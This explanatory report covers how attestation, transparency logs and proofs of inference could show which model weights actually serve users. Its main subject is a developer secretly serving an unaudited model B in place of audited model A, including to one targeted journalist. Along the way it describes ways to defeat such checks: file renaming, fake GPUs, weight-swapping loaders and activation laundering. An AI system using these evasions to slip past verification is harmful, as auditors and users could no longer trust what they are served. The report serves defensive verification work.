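An auditor who has hashed Example-3's weights in person still doesn't know what the developer will later load onto its servers. The developer also controls the server software that would report a hash, so attestation gives this job to a part of the processor that the developer can't easily reprogram. As the machine starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

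In a trusted execution environment, the chip signs a hash of the software it loads. Companies mostly use these environments to keep customers' data private, but the signed hash is the useful part for a model log. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, an AI risk research institute, calls the goal "deployment integrity", meaning assurance that software runs unaltered on a chip. The paper also considers a cruder solution, a chip with one model's weights permanently built into the hardware. Such a chip couldn't run a different model, but developers release new models too often for it to be practical.

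### From start-up to the first message

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI models on Meta's servers to summarise messages and suggest wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper the company revised in October 2026, describes how a phone checks one of these servers before sending it anything.

When the server starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the firmware, the operating system kernel and the start-up settings into one value, the launch digest. The software covered by this digest holds the hash of the next layer and checks that layer before loading it. That layer then checks the application and the model files. An altered layer will either change the launch digest or fail the check by the layer before it.

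The phone then goes through these steps with the server:

1. The phone asks to connect and sends a random number.
2. The server's software creates a new pair of keys inside the protected environment. The chip signs a report that contains the launch digest and firmware version, and hashes that cover the new public key, the random number and the proofs from the log.
3. The server sends the phone this report, along with the proofs, in which the log's operator has signed the hashes of the software.
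4. The phone checks that the chip's signature traces back to AMD's root key, that the random number is its own, and that the firmware is recent enough.
5. The phone checks the log operator's signatures and confirms that the entries are current and that nobody has revoked them.
6. If all the checks succeed, the phone encrypts its request so that only the protected environment can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

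The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report. The public key in the report prevents Meta from showing the phone a report from a genuine server and then decrypting the messages on another machine, because the other machine wouldn't have the private key.

### Why attestation and the log need each other

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started software with a certain hash. The chip would sign the same kind of report for malware, so the phone needs a list of acceptable hashes. If Meta sent each phone a private list, it could add malicious software to one person's list and delete the entry afterwards. If phones instead accept only software listed in a public log, researchers can find an entry for any software the phones accept.

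Without attestation, a log can list one version of the software for years while every server runs another. When the two are combined, a phone can refuse to connect to a server whose software isn't in the log, much as a browser can refuse a certificate that isn't logged.

However, a phone that checks only whether the hash is in the log will accept any current entry, so if the developer has logged both A and B, it will accept either. To connect the answer to an audit, the app would also have to read the entry and check that its audit report covers those weights.

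Private Processing makes it harder for a developer to send auditors' accounts to A and everyone else to B. Requests pass through a relay run by the network company Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta, and the app proves that it is a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying its user. Meta's load balancer therefore chooses a server without knowing who sent the request. With this design, a developer would need the relay operator's help to sort requests by account. It could still sort them by content inside the protected environment, but the sorting program would be part of the logged software, where researchers could find it. Customers' identities would be harder to hide in a paid API, since the developer has to bill customers and often applies settings to their accounts.

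### Private Cloud Compute: logged software, uncertain weights

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts the key to each request only for servers whose attested software matches a release in a public, append-only log. A server running unlisted software might receive the request but couldn't read it.

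Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant updates come out, whichever is sooner. Researchers can see from the log that a new release exists, but they may wait up to three months to examine software that is already handling requests. The published file must match the logged hash, so Apple can't quietly fix a flaw in it during the delay.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs on an ordinary Mac with 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download a release, start it in a virtual machine and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged network position.

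It is less clear whether Apple logs the weights. Apple gives model files the same protection against tampering as its code, so a server should detect a modified weights file. But Apple promises to log measurements of "all code running on PCC", and its announcement doesn't mention logging weights or prompts. The research environment uses "demonstration models", so researchers may not be testing the weights that serve users. *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits' response to the launch, cited the cryptographer Matthew Green's observation that it was unclear which machine-learning code and binaries Apple would release.

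The technical chapters of the Private Cloud Compute security guide may answer the question. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, has captured a version of the guide's table of contents, which lists a chapter on settings that can change while a server runs and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage its behaviour. So Apple can change some of what a server does without restarting it, but the table of contents doesn't show whether model weights are among these assets or whether the log covers them.

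In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these servers handle the most demanding requests, such as those involving complex reasoning, and run models that Apple built using the technology behind Google's Gemini. They contain NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chips. Apple promised to publish all the binaries, as it does for its own servers, and to let researchers test live servers in a research mode. It also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system.

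The new protections were to arrive gradually over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would continue to run in parallel. With the expansion, logging covered hardware as well as software. Apple's announcement still did not commit to logging the hashes of weights or prompts, so an outsider relying only on Apple's public promises could not count on finding a switch from A to B in the log.

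### Private Processing: logged weights and prompts

Meta's white paper lists separate categories, or namespaces, in the WhatsApp log for the language model, the system prompts, the safety-check thresholds and a list of trending topics. This makes the log the closest working example of an entry that covers the serving configuration as well as the weights, though it has no field for an audit report.

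The models and prompts, which Meta calls private artifacts, appear in the log only as hashes. Meta releases the programs to outside researchers, but not these artifacts. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, a security review by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), says that outside vendors could examine the private artifacts under a confidentiality agreement. The October 2026 white paper states that Meta maintains the artifacts internally, and its description of them doesn't mention these vendors. Researchers can therefore learn from the log that Meta has introduced a new model, but not what has changed.

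The phone checks the orchestrator, a server that receives the request and passes parts of it to other servers. The orchestrator checks the attestation of the server that runs the model, and that server loads the weights only if their hash has a valid signature from the log. Because the phone doesn't check the weights itself, it relies on the orchestrator's program to check the model server, which is reasonable if researchers have examined that program.

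Cloudflare keeps the log, so Meta can't add an entry by itself. For each hash Meta submits, Cloudflare records a sequence number and the time, then returns a signature. Researchers can download the entries from Cloudflare. But according to a footnote in the white paper, the log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree. Phones receive Cloudflare's signature without an inclusion proof, and researchers can't request a consistency proof.

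Log entries for base software images expire after weeks and those for models after months, depending on how often Meta updates each component. Meta can revoke an entry early through a list it publishes every three hours, and phones reject a copy of the list whose signature is more than 24 hours old. If Meta replaced model A with model B without revoking A, phones might continue to accept both for months. Accepting both makes updates smoother, but a phone's acceptance then doesn't show which model answered.

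### What the reviewers found

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025 with full access to the source code. They found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing, but they found 28 problems, eight of high severity. By the end of two follow-up reviews that spring, Meta had resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved.

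Hess and colleagues rated the problems by their risk to private messages. They weren't asked whether Meta could substitute one model for another, and several problems they rated minor would be serious for a model log.

| Problem | Severity | Status after the 2025 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Phones didn't check which namespace an entry came from | High | Resolved |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from source | High | Partly resolved |
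| Servers didn't verify the GPU's attestation | High | Resolved |
| Attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines | High | Partly resolved |
| Servers started even if the check on model files failed | Low | Resolved |
| The hash of a set of private files didn't cover their names | Low | Unresolved |
| Entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| The log relied on one honest party | Informational | Unresolved |

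The namespace problem arose because Cloudflare kept several lists, or namespaces, for Meta, including test lists that nobody monitored. An engineer could have put malicious software on a test list, and phones would have accepted it because Cloudflare's signature was genuine. Phones now accept only certain namespaces. A model log would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could record B in an obscure list of experiments and serve it to everyone.

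Servers were supposed to check private files, including the weights, against the log before starting. When the reviewers altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Users could not detect this. If the flaw had remained, Meta could have logged one version of a file and loaded another, and phones would still have connected. The service now stops if the check fails.

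Meta hasn't fixed the problem with file names. Its software hashed the private files in alphabetical order by name and then hashed the list of results, without including the names. If a developer logs a directory with file A named "model" and file B named "spare", it can later rename A to "extra" and B to "model". The contents stay in the same order, so the hash is unchanged, but the server now loads B. Hess and colleagues describe a similar way to smuggle in a malicious file. Meta replied that private files can't run unmeasured code on its servers, which addresses stealing messages but not substituting a model. A manifest that lists each file's name beside its hash would prevent both attacks.

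Meta's servers switched on the confidential mode of the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, but never checked the GPU's own signed report. Hess and colleagues imagined an engineer connecting a device that posed as an NVIDIA GPU and copied the data passing through it. Such a device could presumably also return answers from different weights. The servers now verify the GPU before the main service starts.

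Expiry dates limit how long phones will accept old versions with known flaws. Without them, an engineer could bring back a vulnerable release, and phones would accept it because it was still in the log. At the time of the follow-up reviews, Meta had set base software images to expire after three weeks.

Researchers can inspect Meta's compiled programs but, unlike users of the USB armory, can't fully rebuild them from source, so they have to search the machine code for hidden behaviour, which is slow. Meta has moved the model server to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and now records the origin of each component, but this mostly helps Meta's own staff verify the software.

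The reliance on one honest party would matter most for a model log. Nothing in Cloudflare's list links one entry to the next, so Cloudflare could give one researcher a hash for entry X and later give another researcher a different one. The researchers would have to compare every entry to be sure of finding the discrepancy. Hess and colleagues recommended including the hash of the whole log so far in each new entry, and eventually moving to a Merkle tree. They rated the problem as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of their review. Meta said future versions would include cryptographic verification, but the October 2026 white paper still describes a simple list. A quorum of witnesses would make collusion harder, but only if the list first became a structure that allows consistency proofs.

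### Who checks the measurements at Google

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Google's technical brief on the first release, an outside reviewer confirmed that the system's design met strict privacy and security guidelines, and Google planned to add further transparency and attestation later. Users of that release had to rely mainly on Google and the reviewer, whereas Apple's users can also benefit from the work of any researcher who downloads the software.

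The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system for Google, covering the transparency log, the relay that hides users' addresses, and the attestation between the front-end servers and those that run the models. It noted limits to its coverage of several of these components, including the log. The reviewers of Private Processing similarly didn't examine Cloudflare's part of that system.

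*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of transparency, depending on whether the company, a hired third party or the wider community reviews the system. By that standard, Apple and Meta submit much of their software to community review, while Google's first release relied on third-party review. None of the three has committed to letting the community examine its production weights. If a model is secret, users can probably expect no more than a review by a third party bound to confidentiality.

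### Binding the weights to the measurement

Private Processing checks the model files before loading them, which delays the start for a very large model. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models on protected hardware, uses a Linux feature called dm-verity, which checks each block of data when the server reads it from disk.

dm-verity builds a Merkle tree over the disk image that contains the weights. When the server reads a block, it recomputes the root from that block and the stored hashes, as in an inclusion proof. If the result doesn't match the expected root, the read fails. A developer who replaced A with B on the disk would get an error as soon as the server read a changed block.

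With the usual block size of 4,096 bytes, a 30 GB model has about 7.3 million blocks. Each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so the tree needs four levels and takes up about 240 MB, less than 1% of the model's size.

The expected root has to come from somewhere the developer can't change unnoticed. One way is to put it in the start-up settings, which the chip includes in the launch digest:

weights → dm-verity root → start-up settings → launch digest → chip's signature

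Changing the weights then means changing the root, which changes the launch digest in the signed report. Anyone who knows the right launch digest for A can tell from the report that the server was set up to load A.

The dm-verity root differs from the weights hash 7be2 in the log, even though both cover the same weights, because the root also depends on the block size, a salt, and how the files are arranged on the disk. The log entry would need both values, and an auditor with the files would have to confirm that both came from the same weights. Otherwise the developer could log the weights hash of A next to the root of a disk that contained B.

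Checking the disk doesn't prevent the server's software from changing the weights after reading them. Trail of Bits describes an attack that exploits a common model file format to swap the weights as the model loads. The measured software therefore has to include everything that loads, adjusts or steers the model, and someone has to read it to find out what it does.

### Testing the model inside protected hardware

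The same method would suit the protected evaluations in the August 2026 proposal, with the chip's signature covering both the test results and the hash of the tested weights. An auditor and a developer could proceed like this:

1. The auditor writes a test program, and the developer checks that it won't leak the weights. They agree on the program's hash.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to an environment whose attestation contains that hash.
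3. The program decrypts and hashes the weights, loads the serving configuration, and runs the auditor's questions.
4. The program writes a report that contains the scores and the hashes of the weights, configuration and questions. The chip signs a statement that includes the hash of the report.

If the report names 7be2, readers can look for 7be2 in the log and in the attestation of the server that answers them. The auditor doesn't need to visit the developer, see the weights, or show the developer the questions in advance. AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggests that developers will accept such an arrangement for at least some models.

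If the test runs on the developer's machine, the auditor has to worry that someone has tampered with the hardware, but moving it to the auditor's machine creates a risk that someone will steal the developer's weights. A cloud company with no stake in the result could reassure both sides by hosting the test, although most large cloud companies also develop or invest in AI models.

### Trust in chip makers and buildings

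Attestation shifts trust from the developer's software to the chip. If a chip maker's signing keys leaked, or an employee or government misused them, whoever held the keys could produce a valid report for software that never ran. The maker could also leave a flaw in the firmware, so phones check the firmware's version number.

The owner of a server also has physical access to it, which a remote attacker lacks. Hess and colleagues warn that AMD's technology doesn't withstand every physical attack, and that researchers have extracted signing keys from earlier generations of its chips. Someone with such a key could make a server running B look like it was running A. Companies usually worry about a thief or a rogue employee doing this, but in the A/B case the attacker may be the company that owns the server.

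Meta now logs a hash of the certificate for each approved chip, so outsiders can check the list for chips whose keys are known to be compromised, but they can't tell whether anyone has tampered with a listed chip. The reviewers recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers, records of who has handled each processor, and, eventually, third-party checks.

Apple has gone further with inspections. It takes high-resolution images of the components in its own servers and fits each server with a tamper switch before sealing it. Several teams check the hardware again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. In Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines Apple's claims about this provisioning system for the year to July 2025.

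These measures protect well against outsiders and individual employees. They protect less well against Apple's leadership, because Apple designs the chips in its own servers and writes the phone software that checks them. In the Google data centres, components that could leak users' data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. Deceiving users about those components would therefore take more than one company, although Apple still decides which software its devices trust.

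Large models are also harder to protect because they run on several GPUs at once. Meta notes in its white paper that the H100 GPUs in the first version of its system don't encrypt the fast links between them. Meta considers an attack on these links difficult and is looking at newer GPUs that encrypt them. Until a developer adopts such hardware, it has to rely on the building's physical security to protect data moving between GPUs.

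### What frontier developers offer

No frontier developer is known to offer attested serving with publicly logged weights through its main API. The deployed systems serve particular features in Apple's, Meta's and Google's own products. They still show that attested serving can work for large models and many users, since Apple now uses it to run models built with Gemini technology.

In its paper on confidential inference, Anthropic distinguishes between the model's owner, the person who provides the data, and the service provider that supplies the computers. Protected hardware can keep the weights and the data secret from the service provider. A public model log would instead use the same hardware to let users check up on the model's owner. This works better when the owner rents its computers, because tampering with the chips would then require help from the cloud company.

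Developers also have their own reasons to adopt the technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, points out that a developer could make its weights harder to steal by encrypting them so that only the protected environment can decrypt them. The essay predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such a service could protect users' data without revealing which weights it runs, so the developer would still have to choose to log them.

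API customers would also have to check the attestation themselves, because they can't rely on the developer to vouch for its own server. Their software would have to do this for every new connection, because the developer might attest only some of its servers.

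## Tying the log to a single answer with proofs and re-execution

Attestation verifies a server, but a developer can run attested servers for some of its traffic and ordinary ones for the rest. Checking whether checkpoint A wrote a particular answer therefore requires evidence about that answer. The developer can supply a cryptographic proof, which anyone can check without seeing the weights, or an inspector who has the weights can rerun the request and compare the results. Proofs take a lot of computing, and re-execution requires an inspector whom the developer trusts with its weights, but both methods can be useful without covering every answer.

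### How a proof of inference works

The developer first publishes a commitment C to the weights. When a user sends a prompt x, the developer returns an answer y with a proof π, and the user's software runs a check:

Verify(C, x, y, π) = accept or reject

The software accepts the proof only if the developer has weights that match C and produce y from x, apart from a negligible chance that a false proof passes by luck. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

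Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking the results. Take a tiny table W and the input (4, 5):

```
W = | 2  1 |        2×4 + 1×5 = 13
    | 0  3 |        0×4 + 3×5 = 15
```

The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and uses them to merge the rows of W into one:

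3 × (2, 1) + 7 × (0, 3) = (6, 24)

The merged row times the input gives 6×4 + 24×5 = 144. Merging the claimed results in the same way gives 3×13 + 7×15 = 144, so the results pass. If the developer had claimed 14 instead of 15, the second sum would be 137 and the check would fail. A developer that has to state its results before it learns the random numbers can get false results accepted only by luck. The checker saves no work with only two rows, but a real table has thousands, and a checker who keeps the random numbers secret can reuse the merged row.

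*Maverick* (2026), a system that happens to share its name with Meta's model, uses a similar shortcut. Llama 4's weights take up about 400 GB, but the user's computer needs only 1.2 GB of merged rows and related data, plus a 2.1 GB table that turns text into numbers. The server does no work beyond answering. Because the table is part of the model, the method suits open models better than secret ones.

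In a proof of inference, the user has no part of W, so the developer must also prove that it used the committed weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that works roughly like this:

1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that every step has exactly one right result.
2. It runs the model and lists the intermediate results. An error-correcting code doubles the length of the list, and the developer publishes the Merkle root of the longer version. It has already done the same with the weights.
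3. A hash of everything published so far determines the random numbers for the check and the positions that the developer has to open.
4. The developer opens those positions with inclusion proofs, and the user's software checks that the values fit the model's equations.

The error-correcting code treats a list of k numbers as points on a curve and adds k more points from the same curve. Two different curves of this type meet at no more than k − 1 points, so two lists that differ in even one number differ in more than half of the 2k positions after encoding. Each randomly opened position has a better than even chance of exposing a false list, and opening 30 would fail to expose it less than once in a billion tries.

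### Why the commitment belongs in the log

A proof ties the answer to the commitment C, so it matters where the user got C. If the developer's server supplies it, the developer can give auditors a commitment to A and users a commitment to B, and everyone's proofs will be valid. It could also make a separate commitment for each user. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking.

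A witnessed log can fill that role. The developer adds C to the entry for Example-3, and users' software accepts a proof only if enough witnesses have signed a log that contains C. Witnesses can't prevent a developer from logging both A and B and routing auditors to A and users to B. Proofs help here because an answer from B verifies only against B's commitment, and the user can see that B's entry has no audit report.

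Proofs would also reveal some changes to the serving configuration. Fable 5's hidden safeguard could use steering vectors or an adapter, either of which alters the calculation, so the answer would no longer follow from the committed weights. A modified system prompt is harder to catch because it is part of the model's input, and if the developer keeps it secret, the user can't tell whether it instructs the model to do worse. The log would also need a salted commitment to the prompt.

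### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, in November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word).

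A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread, and doesn't require a GPU. The user also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment, which can be reused for many requests.

Making the proof takes longer. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second when it works on 24 requests at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. *Maverick* reports 58.8 seconds for a single request. Earlier systems were much slower. *TOPLOC* (2025) gives about 23 days for one of them to prove a 2,000-token answer. A more recent system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. *AViD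 Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

FlashProve still needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the serving software vLLM does to process the same text. But Anthropic measured this against reading a prompt, which GPUs do efficiently because they can process all the tokens together. Writing an answer one token at a time takes longer, so the multiple could be lower for a chat with long answers.

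By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text in the 1,024-token window. Users who want assurance about a whole reply have to choose an option that checks every token, which made no measurable difference to speed in Anthropic's tests. Even then, as Solberg points out, the check doesn't detect whether the provider has cut the reply short.

Each commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs, because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. The developer then has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. A service that proved 100 million answers a day would need six new commitments daily, each with its own log entry.

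The biggest obstacle for an existing service is probably the arithmetic. FlashProve proves what a whole-number version of the model would output if it always picked the most likely next token. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and choose at random among likely tokens. In tests on two sets of text, the whole-number version and the 16-bit model had different top tokens at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at 6.8%, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if positions were independent. This fits Ticong's report that none of 192 stored replies from conventional software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

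So an honest developer that kept its current software would fail the strict check. FlashProve also has a check that allows some deviations, but passing it doesn't show how the developer produced the text. To get the full guarantee, the developer has to serve the whole-number version.

FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but these guarantees don't cover the fast C++ program that most people would use to check proofs. A bug in that program could let a false proof through, and a bug in the program that makes the proofs could leak the weights.

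Anthropic envisages outside evaluators using proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one offered to the public, which is the A/B case. Its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), also mentions "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". However, UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve, and the code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact.

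### Sable and FlashProve-Next

Sable, which Solberg developed at MoonMath.ai, covers more of each answer. One proof covers every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop. It can also cover random choices among likely tokens, because those choices follow from a seed. The user helps to determine the seed, so the developer can't keep drawing until it gets the answer it wants. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents.

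Unlike FlashProve, Sable doesn't hide the weights. Each proof reveals a little about them, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Solberg therefore intends it for open models, where it works well with a public log. The commitment is a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the downloaded files, and it can be used for any number of proofs. A customer who rents an open model from a cloud company could compute the root independently, find it in the log and check the company's answers against it.

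In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to do without the whole-number version. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its claims deserve more caution than those of the other two. In Song's design, the developer's usual software answers the request and records intermediate results. Another program later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are right to within normal rounding error. The commitment covers the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as the weights, so it would include much of what the serving configuration hash covers.

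This flexibility comes with a wide tolerance. At the default setting, a developer could skip just under half of the calculation in each part of the model, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch developers trying to save money. A developer that sent a whole request to a cheaper model would fail because every piece would be wrong, but one that changed a few sentences about a politician could go undetected. Reducing the tolerance from about half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

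| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | Ordinary floating point |
| What one proof covers | One token by default, optionally the whole reply | The whole reply, random choices and stopping point | Random samples of the calculation and tokens |
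| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Meant to, but part of the argument is still open |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Life of a commitment | About 16 million requests | Unlimited | Unlimited by design |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, compared with 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. These figures may overstate Sable's advantage, because Solberg compared proving with Sable's own serving software, which reads prompts more slowly than ordinary programs do. Whole-number arithmetic also reduces quality somewhat. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and up to 1.7 points lower on arithmetic word problems.

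### From committed weights to audited weights

A proof of inference shows only that an answer is consistent with the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses that the proof doesn't tie the answer to any outside reference model, so the committed weights may differ from the ones the developer advertised or the auditors tested.

The auditors can supply the missing connection by signing a statement about the same commitment. When they visit the developer to compute 7be2 and test the model, they also confirm that C belongs to the same copy of the weights. They sign a log entry that contains C and the hash of their report. A user whose answer verifies against C can follow C to the auditors' signature and from there to the report. The developer can still commit to B, but the auditors won't sign an entry for B unless they test it or make a mistake.

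FlashProve makes this more awkward than signing an ordinary hash. Its commitment contains secret random values, so the auditors have to watch the developer create it or get those values and recompute it. They also have to test the whole-number version of the model, since that is the version the proofs cover. Each time the commitment has to be replaced, they have to confirm the new one, unless the developer can prove that both contain the same weights.

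### Running the request again

An inspector who has the weights can check an answer by re-running the request, without a cryptographic proof. The developer hands over the prompt, the serving configuration and the random seed, and the inspector runs the request on another machine and compares the answers. This takes about as much computing as generating the answer again. The inspector could be the auditor, the organisation that holds the escrowed copy, or a program in a trusted execution environment. Ordinary users of a closed model can't do this because, as Song notes, they have neither the weights nor the seed.

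With ordinary serving software, even an honest rerun may give different text. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, and the computer rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. If numbers are rounded to three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it has more requests to process at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change as well.

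*TOPLOC* gets around this by comparing the model's internal calculations. While the server answers, it saves a fingerprint of its activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The inspector feeds the finished answer through the model, computes its own fingerprint, and compares the two, allowing for small differences. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the inspector's GPU can process all the tokens at once. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. In the published experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. How well it would detect B depends on how much the extra month of training changed B's activations from A's.

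A matching fingerprint still doesn't show that A generated the answer. A developer could write an answer with B, run the text through A afterwards, and save A's activations. Song calls this laundering. To catch it, the inspector also has to check that A would have generated those tokens. DiFR, another verification method, does this by rerunning the request with the same seed. A should then generate the same tokens except at a few near-ties, where rounding can change which token is selected, so frequent mismatches suggest that another model generated the answer.

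A stricter solution is to make serving reproducible to the last bit. Solberg wrote software for Sable that does this with whole-number arithmetic. Whole-number sums are the same in any order, so a request gives the same result whether the server handles it alone or alongside 31 others. With 32 requests at once, the software generated answers at 79% of the speed of a conventional 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. With one request at a time, it generated answers slightly faster than the conventional version. A developer could adopt such software without producing any proofs, and an inspector could then treat a single different word as evidence of a different model, configuration or seed.

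### Signed receipts

A receipt takes almost no computation by comparison. The developer signs a short statement containing the hashes of the prompt and answer, the model's commitment and the time. Sharif's draft, which gives each deployed model a key for signing answers, would allow something similar. Song objects that a receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

Receipts work better against parties other than the developer. Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which might save money by substituting a cheaper one. The reseller can't forge the developer's signature, so its customers would notice. Receipts also help when a later rerun shows that A couldn't have written an answer. The user can produce the developer's signed claim that it did, so the developer can't say that the user invented the text.

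### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction p of all answers comes from B, and an inspector picks answers at random. One check misses B with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one answer from B is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, 299 checks give a 95% chance, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks.

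| Share of answers from B | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 15,349 |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 299 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. If a proof costs 95 times as much as an answer, proving every answer would make the service 96 times as expensive. Proving 299 answers out of a million would add less than 3% to the cost, and rerunning them would add 0.03%. FlashProve's wearing out would hardly matter either, because at 299 proofs a day, or 13 batches, one commitment would last more than a century.

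The formula assumes that a check always detects B. If a check detects B only with probability d, the inspector has to replace p with p × d. A and B are close relatives and might pick the same token nine times out of ten, so FlashProve's default check of one token would have a d of about 0.1. The inspector would then need 2,995 checks instead of 299, which is a good reason to check whole replies. If honest answers also sometimes fail because of rounding, one failure is weak evidence, and the inspector has to look for more failures than rounding alone would cause.

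Random checks also rarely catch a swap aimed at a few people. The last row of the table corresponds to Fable 5's hidden safeguard. If a developer served B only to one journalist, an inspector who sampled all traffic would almost certainly miss it. A single check of the journalist's own answers would catch it, because p is 100% for that journalist. Users therefore need a right to have their own answers checked, in addition to the inspector's random sample.

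### Choosing the checks after the answers

The probabilities hold only if the developer doesn't know in advance which answers the inspector will check. If it does know, it can send those requests to A and everything else to B, and no number of checks will expose it. The developer therefore has to fix its answers before anyone selects the sample. With a public log, this could work as follows:

1. The developer gives each user a signed receipt. It also adds a leaf to a Merkle tree for each answer, with a salted hash of the prompt and answer and the commitment of the model that supposedly wrote it.
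2. At the end of the day, it publishes the tree's root in the log, and the witnesses sign.
3. A random number that the developer could neither predict nor influence then selects 299 leaves.
4. For each one, the developer supplies the prompt, the answer and an inclusion proof. It then proves the inference or lets the inspector rerun it.

Once the developer learns the selection, it can't replace an answer from B with one from A, because the root would no longer match. A refusal or a lost file has to count as a failed check, because otherwise the developer could withhold or lose only the files that came from B.

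The developer might also leave B's answers out of the tree. A user with a receipt could expose the omission by asking for an inclusion proof, but most users won't bother. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that doesn't depend on users. Devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash everything that passes through, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any of those hashes. The scheme was designed for international agreements on AI. It would require physical access to the data centre, which few developers would grant without such an agreement.

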